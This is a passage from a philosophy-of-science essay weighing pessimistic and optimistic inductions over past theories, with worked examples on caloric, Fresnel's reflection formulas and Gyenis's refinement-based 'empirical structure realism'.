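where *c* is the speed of light. Quantum physicists later reinterpreted these formulas and added new ones that include the electron's spin. Nola follows Jonathan Bain and John Norton, who had traced this sequence in 2001. He argues that electrons fit each formula imperfectly, but better than the one before, while properties such as the charge and the mass-to-charge ratio carry over from theory to theory. The historian Theodore Arabatzis, in *Representing Electrons*, also holds that the large changes in how physicists represented the electron do not undermine its stable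 identity.

### Whether keeping the referent is enough

Nola's rule for descriptions seems to admit some of the entities he wants to exclude, such as caloric, which he counts as a failure. Antoine Lavoisier introduced the matter of heat in much the same way as Plücker's successors introduced cathode rays, writing that "this substance, whatever it is, is the cause of heat". If we remove the guess that it is a substance, as Nola removes Plücker's guess about platinum, the remaining description fits the motion of molecules, and "caloric" would have referred all along. Nola could answer that the idea of a fluid was part of what "caloric" meant, but he would then need to explain why the idea of a ray was not part of what "cathode ray" meant.

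Myrvold (2019), in *It would be possible to do a lengthy dialectical number on this*, gives another reason to be careful about counting the terms that survive. Scientists sometimes keep a term through a radical change of theory, and sometimes drop one even though much of the theory survives. Myrvold asks what we would now be saying if physicists had kept "caloric" and "ether". The count might have been different even if the physics were the same.

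Philip Kitcher, a British philosopher, argued that a term from an old theory can refer on some occasions and not on others. When the chemist Joseph Priestley used "dephlogisticated air" to mean air without phlogiston, he referred to nothing, but when he used it for the gas he had found pleasant to breathe, he referred to oxygen. Kyle Stanford (2003), in *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism*, replied that this does not help realists, because Priestley referred to oxygen only when he was not relying on his theory. If past scientists referred to real things while being wrong about nearly everything else concerning them, we have no reason to trust today's theories about electrons or genes.

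Stanford's objection is fairly strong against the early part of Nola's story. In 1857 all anyone knew about the cause of the green glow was that it made glass glow and responded to magnets, so the continuity from Plücker to Thomson gives little support for optimism. The continuity after 1897 gives more support, because physicists have kept the sign of the charge and the mass-to-charge ratio, which are facts about the particles themselves. They did not keep the early accounts of how electrons behave, such as Bohr's orbits or Paul Drude's picture of electrons in a metal as a classical gas. The history therefore supports trust in the electron's measured properties more than in theories of its behaviour.

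### How many cases an induction needs

Nola acknowledged that he had examined only one case, the electron, and it is a favourable one. He notes that philosophers usually choose it as their example of an unobservable thing that science has shown to exist. Generalising from it is like estimating how long businesses last by studying a famous old bank. Adding the proton and the neutron would not help much if they too were chosen because they survived. Laudan's list has the opposite fault, since he looked for failures.

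In *Some optimism for the pessimist*, a commentary published alongside Nola's chapter, Clarke (2008) called Nola's argument about the electron strong. In Clarke's version, the general conclusion is that future theories will still refer to "many of the same entities". This is easier to defend than Nola's claim of a high frequency, but "many" is compatible with a large number of failures.

In *A Confutation of the Pessimistic Induction*, Seungbae Park (2011) offered an optimistic induction over many more theories. He noticed that each theory on Laudan's list had a successor, and that many of the successors are old too. The oxygen theory replaced phlogiston and the kinetic theory replaced caloric, so if phlogiston and caloric count as past theories, their successors should too. Park thinks that for any hundred past theories that failed, a realist can find a hundred that current science regards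 as approximately true, so the two inductions cancel out.

One of Park's pairs does not work very well. He counts the Copernican theory as a success because its key terms refer, but those terms include "sun" and "planet", which Ptolemy's theory had too. Copernicus also kept circular motions that astronomers later gave up.

Park also argued that most terms of past theories refer. He listed the elements of the periodic table, X-rays, protons, neutrons, neutrinos, black holes and DNA, and said that twentieth-century scientists produced far more such terms than all their predecessors. Even if every earlier term had failed to refer, the failures would be like a cup of salt water in a freshwater lake. A pessimist might reply that twentieth-century theories are current and should not count as past theories. Park answered that any dividing line, such as 1900, would be arbitrary, and that if someone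 found a principled difference between science before and after the line, realists could use it to explain why the old failures are no guide to the present.

The problem with the lake, however, is that many of Park's terms are too new for their survival to tell us much. Similarly, the fact that most people born since 1950 are still alive is poor evidence that they will live for ever, because most of them have not had time to grow old. Nola's version of the induction handles this better, because we check what happened to each term after a fixed number of years. By that test, "neutron" has lasted more than ninety years, and a particle that physicists named last year does not count yet.

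The same problem affects two other attempts described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In 2013 Moti Mizrahi collected 124 examples of theories and picked 40 at random. Scientists still accepted 72 per cent of these, had abandoned 15 per cent and were debating the rest. A random sample is better than a list of favourites, but we can infer little about survival from the percentages unless we know how old the theories are. Ludwig Fahrbach estimated in 2011 that scientific output doubles every 15 to 20 years, and that pessimists take their examples from the first 5 per cent of all scientific work ever done. The best theories of the last 50 to 80 years have been stable, and he expected them to remain so.

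Brad Wray objected that scientists in 1890 or 1950 could have made the same argument, since output was growing then too, and they would have been wrong. The encyclopedia replies that his objection treats science as equally far from the truth at every date. If later theories are closer to the truth, scientists today have more right to be confident than scientists in 1890 had. The reply is fair, but it relies on evidence about particular theories, and the growth in output now adds little support to the argument.

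### Laplace and the speed of sound

Selective realists hold that only the parts of a theory that produced its successes deserve belief, and that those parts have tended to survive in later theories. In 1993 Kitcher distinguished "working posits", which scientists use in their explanations, from "presuppositional posits", which apparently have to exist if the explanations are to be true. Fresnel's waves were working posits, while the ether was presuppositional.

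Psillos developed a similar view independently and proposed a test. An assumption *H* is essential to a prediction if it meets two conditions:

- The theory's other assumptions do not yield the prediction without *H*.
- No other available assumption could take the place of *H*, not counting ones that someone has made up just to get the right answer.

Caloric theory is a good place to try this out, because Laplace used it to correct a famous mistake about sound. The speed of sound depends on how steeply the pressure of air rises when something compresses it. If *p* is the pressure and *ρ* the density, the speed *v* is given by

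*v*² = d*p*/d*ρ*

Newton's calculation in effect assumed that the air stays at the same temperature as a sound wave passes. The pressure is then proportional to the density, so d*p*/d*ρ* = *p*/*ρ*. For air at 0°C and normal pressure (101,325 pascals, and 1.293 kilograms per cubic metre), this gives

*v* = √(*p*/*ρ*) ≈ 280 metres per second

The measured speed is about 331, so Newton's figure is roughly 15 per cent too low.

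Laplace realised that the compressions in a sound wave happen too fast for heat to escape. According to caloric theory, air contains latent caloric, which does not affect a thermometer, and squeezing the air turns some of it into sensible caloric, which does. The air in each compression therefore warms up, and its pressure rises more than Newton had allowed for. In this case the pressure is proportional to *ρ*ᵞ, where *γ* is the heat needed to warm some air by one degree at constant pressure, divided by the heat needed at constant volume. This makes d*p*/d*ρ* equal to *γp*/*ρ*. With the modern value for air, *γ* = 1.4,

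*v* = √(*γp*/*ρ*) ≈ 1.18 × 280 ≈ 331 metres per second

Physicists still use this formula, but they no longer believe in caloric. They explain the warming by the work done to compress the air.

Psillos does not credit the result to caloric. Whether or not heat is a fluid, the calculation requires only that compression warms air and that the heat has no time to escape. Both assumptions are still part of physics.

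Hasok Chang disagreed in *Preservative Realism and Its Discontents* (2002). He argued from the historical record that beliefs about the properties of material caloric, which later physicists rejected, were central to the theory's successes. Laplace's calculation of the speed of sound shows why someone might think so. Laplace needed to explain how air could get hotter when no heat had entered it, and the release of latent caloric gave him an explanation several decades before physicists accepted that work can turn into heat.

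Psillos and Chang may be answering different questions. Chang's point concerns why a caloric theorist would have expected the air to warm up, while Psillos is concerned with what the calculation needs. People could also feel air getting warm when they compressed it, so Laplace's step had some support that did not depend on caloric. Psillos's analysis seems to be enough to show that the success was no miracle. But if realists also want to know which parts of today's theories to believe, they need to know whether scientists can recognise the essential parts at the time, and the historical reasoning matters for that question.

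Philosophers still debate the case of caloric. In *Metahistorical reasoning and philosophical disagreement*, Dubian Cañas (2025) uses this dispute to ask how philosophers can resolve a disagreement when both sides appeal to the same historical episode, and argues that basic standards of good historical work are robust enough to help.

Chang also objected that an assumption's survival does not show that it is true. Scientists might keep an assumption because it is convenient or because nobody has thought to question it. Psillos replied in 2009 that realists argue in two steps. They first show that the assumptions behind past successes have lasted and still contribute to new successes. They then argue that the best explanation of this is that the assumptions are roughly true. The second step is the no-miracles argument applied to parts of theories, so it will not persuade anyone who rejected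 that argument for whole theories.

### The charge of hindsight

Stanford's best-known objection to selective realism, from his 2006 book, is that realists pick out the surviving parts with hindsight. They use the present theory to judge both which parts of an old theory were true and which parts produced its successes. Agreement between the two judgements is therefore "virtually guaranteed", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him. For example, someone who has learned modern thermodynamics will naturally say that Laplace succeeded because he was right about rapid compression, and will treat the caloric as inessential to his success.

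Psillos answered that a theory's successes, and the assumptions behind them, would be the same if nobody had ever replaced it, so historians can first work out where the successes came from and then check what survived. He gave the example of Mercury's orbit. Newtonian astronomers attributed 531 arcseconds of its turning per century to the pull of the other planets, which left 43 unexplained. They knew that the 531 came from the law of attraction together with the planets' effects on one another. Einstein accepted this analysis and required his own theory to yield Newton's law as a limiting case.

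The example shows that someone can identify the source of a success without knowing the later theory, but not that scientists usually can. Stanford had already argued in 2003 that their record is bad. At the end of his 1873 treatise on electricity, Maxwell insisted that energy passing from one body to another must exist in some "medium or substance" on the way. Lavoisier found it hard to conceive of the phenomena of heat without a fluid. The biologist August Weismann argued in 1892 that different kinds of cell must contain different hereditary material, since otherwise they could not develop differently, but almost all the cells of a body carry the same genes. Later scientists abandoned the part of the theory that each man had thought indispensable. Stanford draws a new pessimistic induction from such cases. If leading scientists could not tell which parts of their theories were essential,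 we probably can't either.

However, these scientists were reporting what they could conceive of, which is not Psillos's test. Anyone who worked through the calculations in 1873 could have seen that they use the equations for the fields and never the medium's material. Poincaré gave his verdict on Fresnel's equations several years before most physicists abandoned the ether, so he judged correctly, without hindsight, which parts would last. But by the same rule he would have dismissed atoms. One success and one failure do not establish that the method is reliable, but they suggest that the task is not hopeless.

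Vickers had suggested that Kirchhoff's prediction needed only part of his false assumption, and in 2017 he generalized the idea. He argued that realists can answer the historical argument without identifying the parts that deserve belief, as long as each false assumption behind a success implied some weaker claim that would have been enough for that success. For example, Laplace believed that squeezing air releases latent caloric. This implies that squeezing warms air, which is all he needed. According to the encyclopedia, critics think the proposal cannot handle new cases from nuclear physics and from the old theory that bad air causes disease. Even if it can, it applies only to past theories after they fail. Alai (2024), in *Second-level evidence for future-proof science?*, takes up the harder question of whether we can identify securely true hypotheses in current science.

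Vickers noticed a difficulty with his own proposal. Once we start replacing assumptions with weaker ones, it is not obvious where to stop. Physicists derive predictions by calculation, and the calculation would work equally well if we believed only the equations and had no view about what they describe.

### Fresnel's equations for reflected light

Structural realists are optimistic only about the equations. The British philosopher John Worrall revived Poincaré's view in 1989, using the same main example, the move from Fresnel's theory of light to Maxwell's. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* quotes, he wrote that the theory's form or structure carried over, which is more than its correct predictions but less than the full theory.

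Fresnel's formulas say how much light a surface reflects. Suppose that light passes from a material with refractive index *n*₁ into one with index *n*₂. (The index is the speed of light in empty space divided by its speed in the material.) Let *i* and *r* be the angles that the incoming and the refracted ray make with the perpendicular to the surface. They obey Snell's law, *n*₁ sin *i* = *n*₂ sin *r*. If the incoming wave has amplitude 1, Fresnel's formulas give the amplitude *R* of the reflected wave. For light that vibrates parallel to the surface,

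*R* = −sin(*i* − *r*) / sin(*i* + *r*)

and for light that vibrates in the plane containing the incoming and reflected rays,

*R* = tan(*i* − *r*) / tan(*i* + *r*)

Fresnel thought of the amplitudes as movements of the ether. To get the first formula, he assumed that the ether on the two sides of the surface moves together. If *T* is the amplitude of the wave that enters the second material, this means that

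1 + *R* = *T*

He also assumed that no energy is lost, and that the ether is denser in materials with a higher index, in proportion to *n*². The energy balance is then

*n*₁ cos *i* (1 − *R*²) = *n*₂ cos *r* *T*²

where the cosines allow for the change in the beam's width. Since 1 − *R*² is (1 + *R*)(1 − *R*), dividing this equation by the one before it leaves

*n*₁ cos *i* (1 − *R*) = *n*₂ cos *r* *T*

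In Maxwell's theory, *R* and *T* are strengths of the electric field. The electric field along the surface has to be the same on both sides, which gives 1 + *R* = *T*. The magnetic field along the surface also has to be the same on both sides if the materials are non-magnetic, as glass is, and this gives the last equation above. Both theories therefore lead to the same pair of equations, and solving them gives

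*R* = (*n*₁ cos *i* − *n*₂ cos *r*) / (*n*₁ cos *i* + *n*₂ cos *r*)

Snell's law turns this into Fresnel's formula with the sines. The formula with the tangents also follows from Maxwell's theory, by similar steps.

For light that falls straight onto glass from air, both angles are zero and both cosines are 1. With *n*₁ = 1 and *n*₂ = 1.5,

*R* = (1 − 1.5) / (1 + 1.5) = −0.2

The minus sign means that the reflection turns the wave upside down. Intensity is proportional to the square of the amplitude, so the glass reflects 0.2² = 0.04, or 4 per cent, of the light. The other 96 per cent enters the glass. A physicist who believes in the ether will calculate the same correct figures as one who does not.

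Wright (2017), in *Fresnel's Laws, ceteris paribus*, agrees that Fresnel's laws survived and that this supports structural realism, but calls philosophers' usual account of the episode "badly distorted". Maxwell and his followers went on believing in an ether rather than replacing it with a field that exists on its own, and the break came only with Einstein. This correction does little to weaken Worrall's argument, since the equations survived that later change as well.

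A more serious objection is that if we know only structure, we may know very little. Structural realists often express a theory's structure by replacing each term for an unobservable thing with "something", so that "electrons make the glass glow" becomes "there is something that makes the glass glow". The mathematician Max Newman pointed out in 1928, in reply to Russell, that such claims are too easy to satisfy. For any twelve people, there is *some* relation that puts them in order from first to last, because we can write their names in a list. Similarly, if a theory is reduced to the claim that some relations with a certain pattern hold among unobservable things, it will be true as long as there are enough things and its predictions about what we observe are correct.

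The natural reply is that the relations must be physical ones, not arbitrary lists. In Fresnel's case, this would mean that light involves something that vibrates at right angles to its direction of travel, carries energy and obeys these equations at a surface. That claim is substantial and has survived, but it describes what light is like as well as its structure, so it is close to what a selective realist would say.

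Stanford objected that equations can survive without describing anything important. His example is Francis Galton's 1897 law of inheritance, which says that a child gets a quarter of its hereditary material from each parent and the rest from more distant generations in shrinking fractions. The fractions are still useful for predicting averages in some populations, but geneticists do not think that inheritance works that way. Psillos raised a related doubt, discussed in Stemeroff (2022), that keeping old equations might be just "a pragmatic feature of scientific practice". Physicists have good reason to reuse mathematics that works, whether or not it matches the structure of the world. However, this does not fully explain Fresnel's case, because Maxwell arrived at his equations by studying electricity and magnetism, and Fresnel's formulas can be derived from them without having been built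 in.

Worrall's example is also unusually favourable, because the equations survived exactly. They did so because Fresnel and Maxwell both described light as a wave that vibrates across its direction of travel, and both needed two conditions at the surface. The density of Fresnel's ether plays the same role in the algebra as a material's electrical properties do in Maxwell's theory. Most equations in physics have not survived exactly. The two formulas for the electron's energy are different functions of momentum and, apart from a constant, agree closely only at low speeds. Newton's law of gravity likewise survives in general relativity only as an approximation. Most cases would therefore count against an induction to exact survival. Structural realists usually claim only that old equations survive approximately, so they have to say how close an old equation must come to a new one, and under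 what conditions, for its structure to count as preserved.

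## Optimism about the differences a theory can detect

Anyone who says that old equations survive approximately has to say how close they must come to the new ones. Gyenis avoids this problem by asking instead whether physicists using the new theory can still tell apart the situations they could tell apart with the old one. For example, an astronomer using Newton's theory can tell a solar system with eight planets from one with nine, and so can an astronomer using general relativity, who no longer believes in a gravitational force. Gyenis expects that future physicists will still be able to make every distinction of this kind that present physicists can.

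Gyenis's motive came from the philosophy of mind. Physicalists hold that everything is physical or depends on something physical, and Hempel's dilemma (after the philosopher Carl Hempel) is about what "physical" means. If it means whatever current physics describes, physicalism is probably false, because current physics is incomplete. If it means whatever some future physics will describe, nobody yet knows what physicalism means. Gyenis wanted a relation between theories that would outlast changes in physics, and he argued that he had found one, using an induction over past physics that does not depend on any view about minds.

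### Descriptions that fit a region

Gyenis starts from what he calls a history-description, any account of how things might unfold in some part of the world for some time. In Newtonian mechanics, a history-description is a solution of the equations of motion, such as a set of orbits. In thermodynamics, it might give the pressure, temperature and volume of a box of gas at noon and five minutes later. Philosophers disagree about whether theories consist of sentences, mathematical models or something else, and readers can substitute whichever they prefer for history-descriptions.

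Write *H*(*T*) for the set of all history-descriptions of a theory *T*. Most of them describe nothing that ever happens, so the next step is to pick out the ones that fit. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen had called a theory empirically adequate if at least one of its models matches the reports of all observable phenomena. No current theory of physics passes that test, so Gyenis applies the idea to one description and one region at a time. A region is a place over a stretch of time, such as the solar system for ten years. A history-description *h* of *T* is empirically adequate to a region *R* if it meets these conditions:

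- *Idealization.* It represents certain observable aspects of what happens, and *T* permits it to leave out the others.
- *Localization.* It represents those aspects throughout *R*, and only in *R*.
- *Approximation.* The values it gives for observable quantities match the measurements made in *R*, within a margin of error that *T* permits.

A description can meet all of these conditions even if everything it implies about unobservable things is false.

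The empirical content of *R* according to *T* is the set of all the theory's history-descriptions that fit *R* in this sense:

*e*(*T*, *R*) = { *h* in *H*(*T*) : *h* is empirically adequate to *R* according to *T* }

For Newton's theory and the solar system over ten years, Gyenis gives four descriptions that belong to the set. One treats the Sun and the Earth as two points and ignores everything else. Another has ten points, for the Sun and nine planets, including Pluto. A third replaces the points with solid spheres, and a fourth replaces the spheres with ten clouds made of 10⁵⁵ tiny elastic balls. The fourth is quite wrong about what planets consist of, but it gets their motions right to within the errors that nineteenth-century astronomers accepted.

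Over a million years, none of these descriptions fits. The 43 arcseconds per century that Newtonian calculations miss in Mercury's orbit come to only about 4 in ten years, but a million years is 10,000 centuries, and if the error keeps growing at the same rate, it reaches

43 × 10,000 = 430,000 arcseconds ≈ 119 degrees

or about a third of a full turn. No Newtonian astronomer would accept such an error, and adding more detail to the description does not help. Gyenis concludes that the empirical content of this region according to Newton's theory is the empty set.

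This conclusion depends on what a description may leave out. If a ten-year description can ignore every planet but the Earth, it is not obvious why a million-year description cannot ignore Mercury. A Newtonian description of only the outer planets' orbits might remain acceptable for much longer, because relativity makes far less difference to them. Gyenis answers that descriptions in Newton's theory cannot ignore the positions and velocities of objects, which is a little hard to reconcile with his ten-year case. The example works if we stipulate that the description must include Mercury's orbit.

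With that stipulation, he compares three theories by whether they have any adequate descriptions of a region:

| Theory | Certain very small regions | Solar system, ten years | Solar system, a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newtonian physics | None | Some | None |
| General relativity | None | Some | Some |
| Quantum mechanics | Some | Some | None |

Newton's theory fails in the small regions because of quantum effects. Quantum mechanics fails over the million years because physicists have not yet extended it to curved space-time. A theory's domain of empirical adequacy, as Gyenis calls it, consists of the regions where at least one of its descriptions is adequate. If *every* description in *H*(*T*) fits a region, no observation there could count against the theory. When only some descriptions fit, he regards the theory's claim about the region as riskier the fewer of them fit.

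### Sorting regions into groups

A theory can assign the same empirical content to different regions. Suppose two boxes of gas stand in different rooms for five minutes, in equilibrium and with the same pressure, temperature and volume. Thermodynamics describes both boxes in exactly the same way. Statistical mechanics describes them differently, because it includes the motions of the molecules, which presumably differ between the boxes.

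If we group together all the regions that have the same empirical content according to *T*, every region ends up in exactly one group. Mathematicians call such a sorting a partition. Gyenis calls this one the empirical structure of *T*, which we can write as *E*(*T*). Two regions *R*₁ and *R*₂ are in the same group of *E*(*T*) exactly when

*e*(*T*, *R*₁) = *e*(*T*, *R*₂)

The partition consists only of sets of regions. It contains no forces, orbits or molecules, so we can compare the partitions of two theories that describe the world in completely different terms.

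To compare them, Gyenis borrows the term "supervenience". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) explains the general idea with a forger who copies a painting by El Greco exactly, molecule by molecule. The copy must have the same colours and shapes as the original, because two paintings cannot differ in those without differing in their molecules. So the colours and shapes supervene on the molecules. In the same way, an older theory *T* supervenes on a newer theory *T*′ if regions never differ according to *T* without also differing according to *T*′. In symbols, for all regions *R*₁ and *R*₂,

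if *e*(*T*, *R*₁) ≠ *e*(*T*, *R*₂), then *e*(*T*′, *R*₁) ≠ *e*(*T*′, *R*₂)

This is the same as requiring *E*(*T*′) to refine *E*(*T*), which means that every group in the new partition lies inside a single group of the old one.

For a small example, suppose that there are only four regions, each containing a box of gas:

| Box | Temperature | Pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20°C | 1 atmosphere |
| 2 | 20°C | 2 atmospheres |
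| 3 | 80°C | 2 atmospheres |
| 4 | 80°C | 3 atmospheres |

If an old theory describes only temperature, it sorts the boxes into {1, 2} and {3, 4}. If its successor describes both temperature and pressure, the new groups are {1}, {2}, {3} and {4}. Each new group lies inside one of the old groups, so the successor refines the old theory.

Now suppose that the successor describes only pressure. It sorts the boxes into {1}, {2, 3} and {4}. It has more groups than the old theory, and it separates five of the six pairs of boxes, while the old theory separated four. But a refinement must keep every distinction the old theory made, however many it adds. The successor does not refine the old theory, because it puts boxes 2 and 3 together, which the old theory kept apart.

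Gyenis works out one real case, Newton's theory of gravity and general relativity. Suppose that two ten-year regions differ according to Newton's theory but not according to general relativity. Newtonian astronomers could then successfully make a distinction that relativists could not. Gyenis says that this never happens if general relativity inherits all the empirical successes of Newton's theory, "as is widely believed". General relativity does, however, separate some million-year regions that Newton's theory puts in one group, because Newton's theory has no adequate descriptions of solar systems over that length of time. The argument depends mainly on the premise about inherited successes, and the usual support for it is that Newton's theory is a limiting case of general relativity.

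Refinement is also transitive. If Newton's theory refines Kepler's, and general relativity refines Newton's, then general relativity refines Kepler's. Approximate agreement may not carry over in this way, because many small changes can add up to a large one. Showing only that each theory roughly preserves the equations of the one before it therefore does not show that the latest theory resembles the first.

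Physicists use several theories at once, so Gyenis extends the definition to collections of theories. He uses "physics at a certain time" to mean all the theories of physics that are generally accepted at that time. Today this includes quantum mechanics and general relativity, neither of which refines the other. One collection supervenes on another if, whenever a theory in the first separates two regions, some theory in the second separates them too. For instance, if physicists accept both the temperature theory and the pressure theory of the four boxes, their physics separates every pair of boxes.

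### The premise and the prediction

The induction's historical premise is that later physics has so far refined the empirical structure of earlier physics. Its conclusion is that future physics will refine the empirical structure of current physics. Gyenis calls the two claims together "empirical structure realism". The prediction would fail if physicists discarded a theory that could successfully separate some pair of regions and were left with no accepted theory that could.

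He does not try to prove the premise, and says he had no room to defend it. In an earlier version of the argument, *Elmélet-szuperveniencia fizikalizmus és a fizika jövőbeli változásai*, Gyenis (2022) gives more examples. He imagines a twin of our solar system on the far side of the galaxy, with its own Ptolemaic astronomers, who think everything revolves around their planet. The twin system might have an extra planet, or its sun might take 25 hours to go round instead of 24. Ptolemaic astronomers could detect either difference, and so could followers of Kepler. He thinks the same holds for the changes from Kepler to Newton and from Newton to Einstein.

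His other example is heat. Suppose a chemical reaction warms a small sealed box of gas, which we then place against a similar box at room temperature until the two are equally warm. If we repeat the experiment with twice as much of the reacting chemicals, both boxes end up warmer than before. A caloric theorist will say that more caloric has spread through them, while a kinetic theorist will say that their molecules have more energy. Both can tell the two experiments apart using essentially the same measurements.

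These examples make the premise plausible, but they are not a representative sample of the history of physics. They are also fairly easy cases, because people who accept neither theory can notice an extra planet or a higher thermometer reading. A harder test would be a case where an old theory helped people make a distinction they would otherwise have missed, and its successor was about something else. If physicists lost such a distinction, that would be an example of Kuhn loss, a success of an older theory that its successor does not reproduce.

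A later theory need not preserve every distinction that scientists believed in. Newton thought that bodies have absolute velocities, so he distinguished a solar system at rest from one drifting through space at constant speed. But both descriptions fit the same regions, so a later theory can drop absolute velocity without losing any distinction of the kind Gyenis cares about. He points out that the debate between Newton and Leibniz had made this clear long before general relativity. This helps him answer Kyle Stanford's complaint about hindsight, since physicists can find out what their theory really distinguishes without waiting for the next one. He also sets aside imaginary successes, such as the detection of N-rays, which depended on careless experiments.

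### Compatibility with the pessimistic induction

Gyenis's induction concerns the ability to tell regions apart, while the pessimists' induction concerns entities, properties and what terms refer to, so the two can use the same historical cases without conflict. For instance, when physicists moved from Newton's theory to Einstein's, they gave up gravitational force but kept every distinction between planetary motions. If every past change was like this, both inductions have true premises. Their conclusions can also both be true, since future physicists may stop believing in much of what present theories describe and still be able to tell apart everything that we can.

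In the 2022 article, Gyenis notes, for example, that physicists can distinguish a situation with one electron from one with two without first deciding whether an electron is a solid ball, a packet of waves or only a useful fiction. A pessimist who expects physics to give up electrons can therefore agree that physicists will keep making this distinction, perhaps in terms nobody has thought of yet.

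Pessimists even need old theories to have made some correct distinctions, because their argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, is about theories that scientists abandoned despite their empirical successes. But Laudan's claim contradicts the optimists' premise if the lost successes he pointed to included telling regions apart.

The two inductions may also conflict over the idea of a region. Gyenis takes the idea of a space-time region from general relativity, and a pessimist might expect future physicists to abandon space-time along with everything else. Gyenis replies that they could treat regions as approximations to whatever replaces them, and that researchers already require any quantum theory of gravity to recover the space-time of general relativity in a limit. This reply is reasonable, but it assumes that the next theory will preserve something corresponding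 to the regions themselves, in addition to how they are sorted.

### Whether refinement is too easy

Nobody seems to have published a reply to the 2025 article yet. The objections below come from working through its definitions, although philosophers of mind have raised similar objections to other kinds of supervenience.

The definition requires a successor to detect some difference wherever the old theory did, but not necessarily the same difference. Suppose that the four boxes of gas happen to have four different weights, and that the new theory describes only weight. It separates every pair of boxes, so it refines the theory of temperature. But nobody could use it to work out which boxes are hot, so the old theory's predictions are lost.

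The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a claim of supervenience states that two things vary together but doesn't explain why. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adds that supervenience can hold between unrelated things. For example, the sum of 2 + 2 supervenes on the colour someone is wearing, because the sum never changes and so never changes without a change in colour. The Open Encyclopedia also quotes the philosopher Simon Blackburn, who called supervenience "usually quite uninteresting by itself" and thought that the interesting part is why it holds.

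In the philosophy of mind, Jaegwon Kim held that global supervenience, which compares whole possible worlds instead of regions, is too weak to show that minds depend on bodies in any interesting way. Paull and Sider replied in *In Defense of Global Supervenience* (1992) that his arguments are unsound. But their defence would not carry over directly to the relation between past and future physics, because Gyenis compares only regions that actually exist. Supervenience normally means that there *cannot* be a difference of one kind without a difference of the other, while his version requires only that no such difference ever occurs.

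This restriction allows the theory of weight to succeed. We could heat box 1 without measurably changing its weight. If the definition also covered merely possible regions, it would therefore include two boxes with the same weight and different temperatures, which the theory of weight would not separate. Terence Horgan set a precedent in 1982 by proposing a kind of supervenience that compares space-time regions within and across possible worlds. Gyenis suggests extending his own definition with John Norton's account of possibility, which relies on inductive evidence and not just on consistency with a theory's laws, but he leaves the details for later work.

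Even without coincidences, a sufficiently detailed theory will distinguish almost any two regions, because the molecules in two rooms are practically never arranged in the same way. Such a theory refines thermodynamics whether or not anyone can calculate a temperature from it. The great achievement of statistical mechanics was to connect temperature with the motion of molecules, but a theory can refine thermodynamics without making any such connection. Gyenis admits in the 2022 article that supervenience is a weak relation, and he says in the later one that we would learn more from an account of how the theories' descriptions are related.

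### Descriptions without laws

A theory can also refine another by having no laws. Start with Newtonian mechanics, *N*, and remove the laws of motion and gravity, so that any continuous motion of the planets counts as a history-description. Call the result *K*, and keep the same margins of error and the same rules about what a description may leave out. Every Newtonian description is also in *H*(*K*), and it fits the same regions as before. For any region *R*,

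*e*(*N*, *R*) = the descriptions in *e*(*K*, *R*) that are also in *H*(*N*)

If two regions have the same content according to *K*, they therefore have the same content according to *N*, so *K* refines Newtonian mechanics. Physicists who replaced *N* with *K* would give up every prediction in Newtonian astronomy, but the change would still satisfy the definition.

*K* would seem to do better than *N*. It has adequate descriptions of the solar system over a million years, because some continuous motion matches Mercury's actual motion. It would also count as making risky claims, since hardly any of its descriptions fit a given region. But it rules nothing out in advance, and we have to observe the planets to know which description fits. In this respect *K* is only a catalogue of possible observations, and a large enough catalogue separates every pair of regions that any theory about the same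 observations could separate.

*K* is not a counterexample to the induction, because the induction concerns theories that physicists accept, and no physicist would accept *K* as a theory. But physicists would reject *K* because they demand laws, not because it fails the requirement of refinement. If we knew only that future physics will refine present physics, we could not conclude that its predictions will be any good. We would also need to know something about the standards by which physicists choose theories.

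### Failures and margins of error

A further problem is that even when a theory has no adequate description of a region, the formula assigns the region an empirical content, namely the empty set. Suppose that a successor to the temperature theory describes boxes 3 and 4 correctly but has no adequate description of boxes 1 and 2. Boxes 1 and 2 then have the same empty content, so the successor's groups are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, as before. It counts as refining the old theory, although it has lost half of the old theory's successes.

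Only a limited number of failures can go unnoticed in this way. All the regions where the successor fails have the same empty content, so they form one group, and for the successor to refine the old theory, that group must lie inside a single group of the old partition. If the successor failed for boxes 2 and 3, for example, it would group them together and no longer refine the old theory.

The earlier version of the argument does not have this problem. In the 2022 article, Gyenis defines supervenience by requiring that the newer theory have adequate descriptions of *both* regions, and that these descriptions differ. He also says that later physics must remain adequate wherever earlier physics was. Adding the adequacy condition to the 2025 definition would be easy, and he seems to intend it, since he predicts that future physicists will recognize the old differences "in an empirically successful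 way".

Theories that never worked raise the reverse problem. If a theory has no adequate description of any region, all regions have the same empty content, and its partition has only one group, which every other partition refines. Replacing such a theory would therefore always count as a favourable instance of the induction. A long list of favourable instances is impressive only if the old theories on it distinguished between many regions.

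Refinement has one strict requirement, which is that the new theory must distinguish measurements at least as finely as the old one did wherever those measurements are the only difference between two regions. Suppose old astronomers recorded positions to the nearest arcminute (a sixtieth of a degree), but their successors accept records only to the nearest degree. A planet at 10°5′ and one at 10°20′ are then both recorded as 10°. If the two situations differ in no other way, the new theory does not distinguish them, so it does not refine the old one.

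But a successor could be far less *accurate* than its predecessor and still refine it. Suppose that both theories use precise records and allow a planet to be anywhere along its orbit, and that the new one tolerates errors of up to 5°. For a planet observed at 10°, every description that puts it between 5° and 15° is acceptable. For a planet observed at 11°, the range is 6° to 16°. Because these ranges differ, the theory distinguishes the two situations even though its margin of error is much larger than the 1° between them.

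### Old theories that stay in use

The definition of physics at a time also makes the result easier to obtain. Every theory refines itself, so if physicists adopt new theories and keep all the old ones, the new collection separates every pair of regions that the old one did, no matter what the new theories are like. In the four-box example, physicists lose the distinction between boxes 2 and 3 if they replace the temperature theory with the pressure theory, but they keep it if they use both theories.

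Physicists still use many old theories, such as classical thermodynamics alongside statistical mechanics and Newtonian mechanics alongside relativity. If these count as accepted theories, their survival is enough to preserve the distinctions they make, and the induction doesn't show whether relativity or statistical mechanics could have made those distinctions alone. Gyenis himself relies on the survival of old theories when he replies to alleged cases of Kuhn loss, pointing out that an equation physicists never discarded still belongs to physics.

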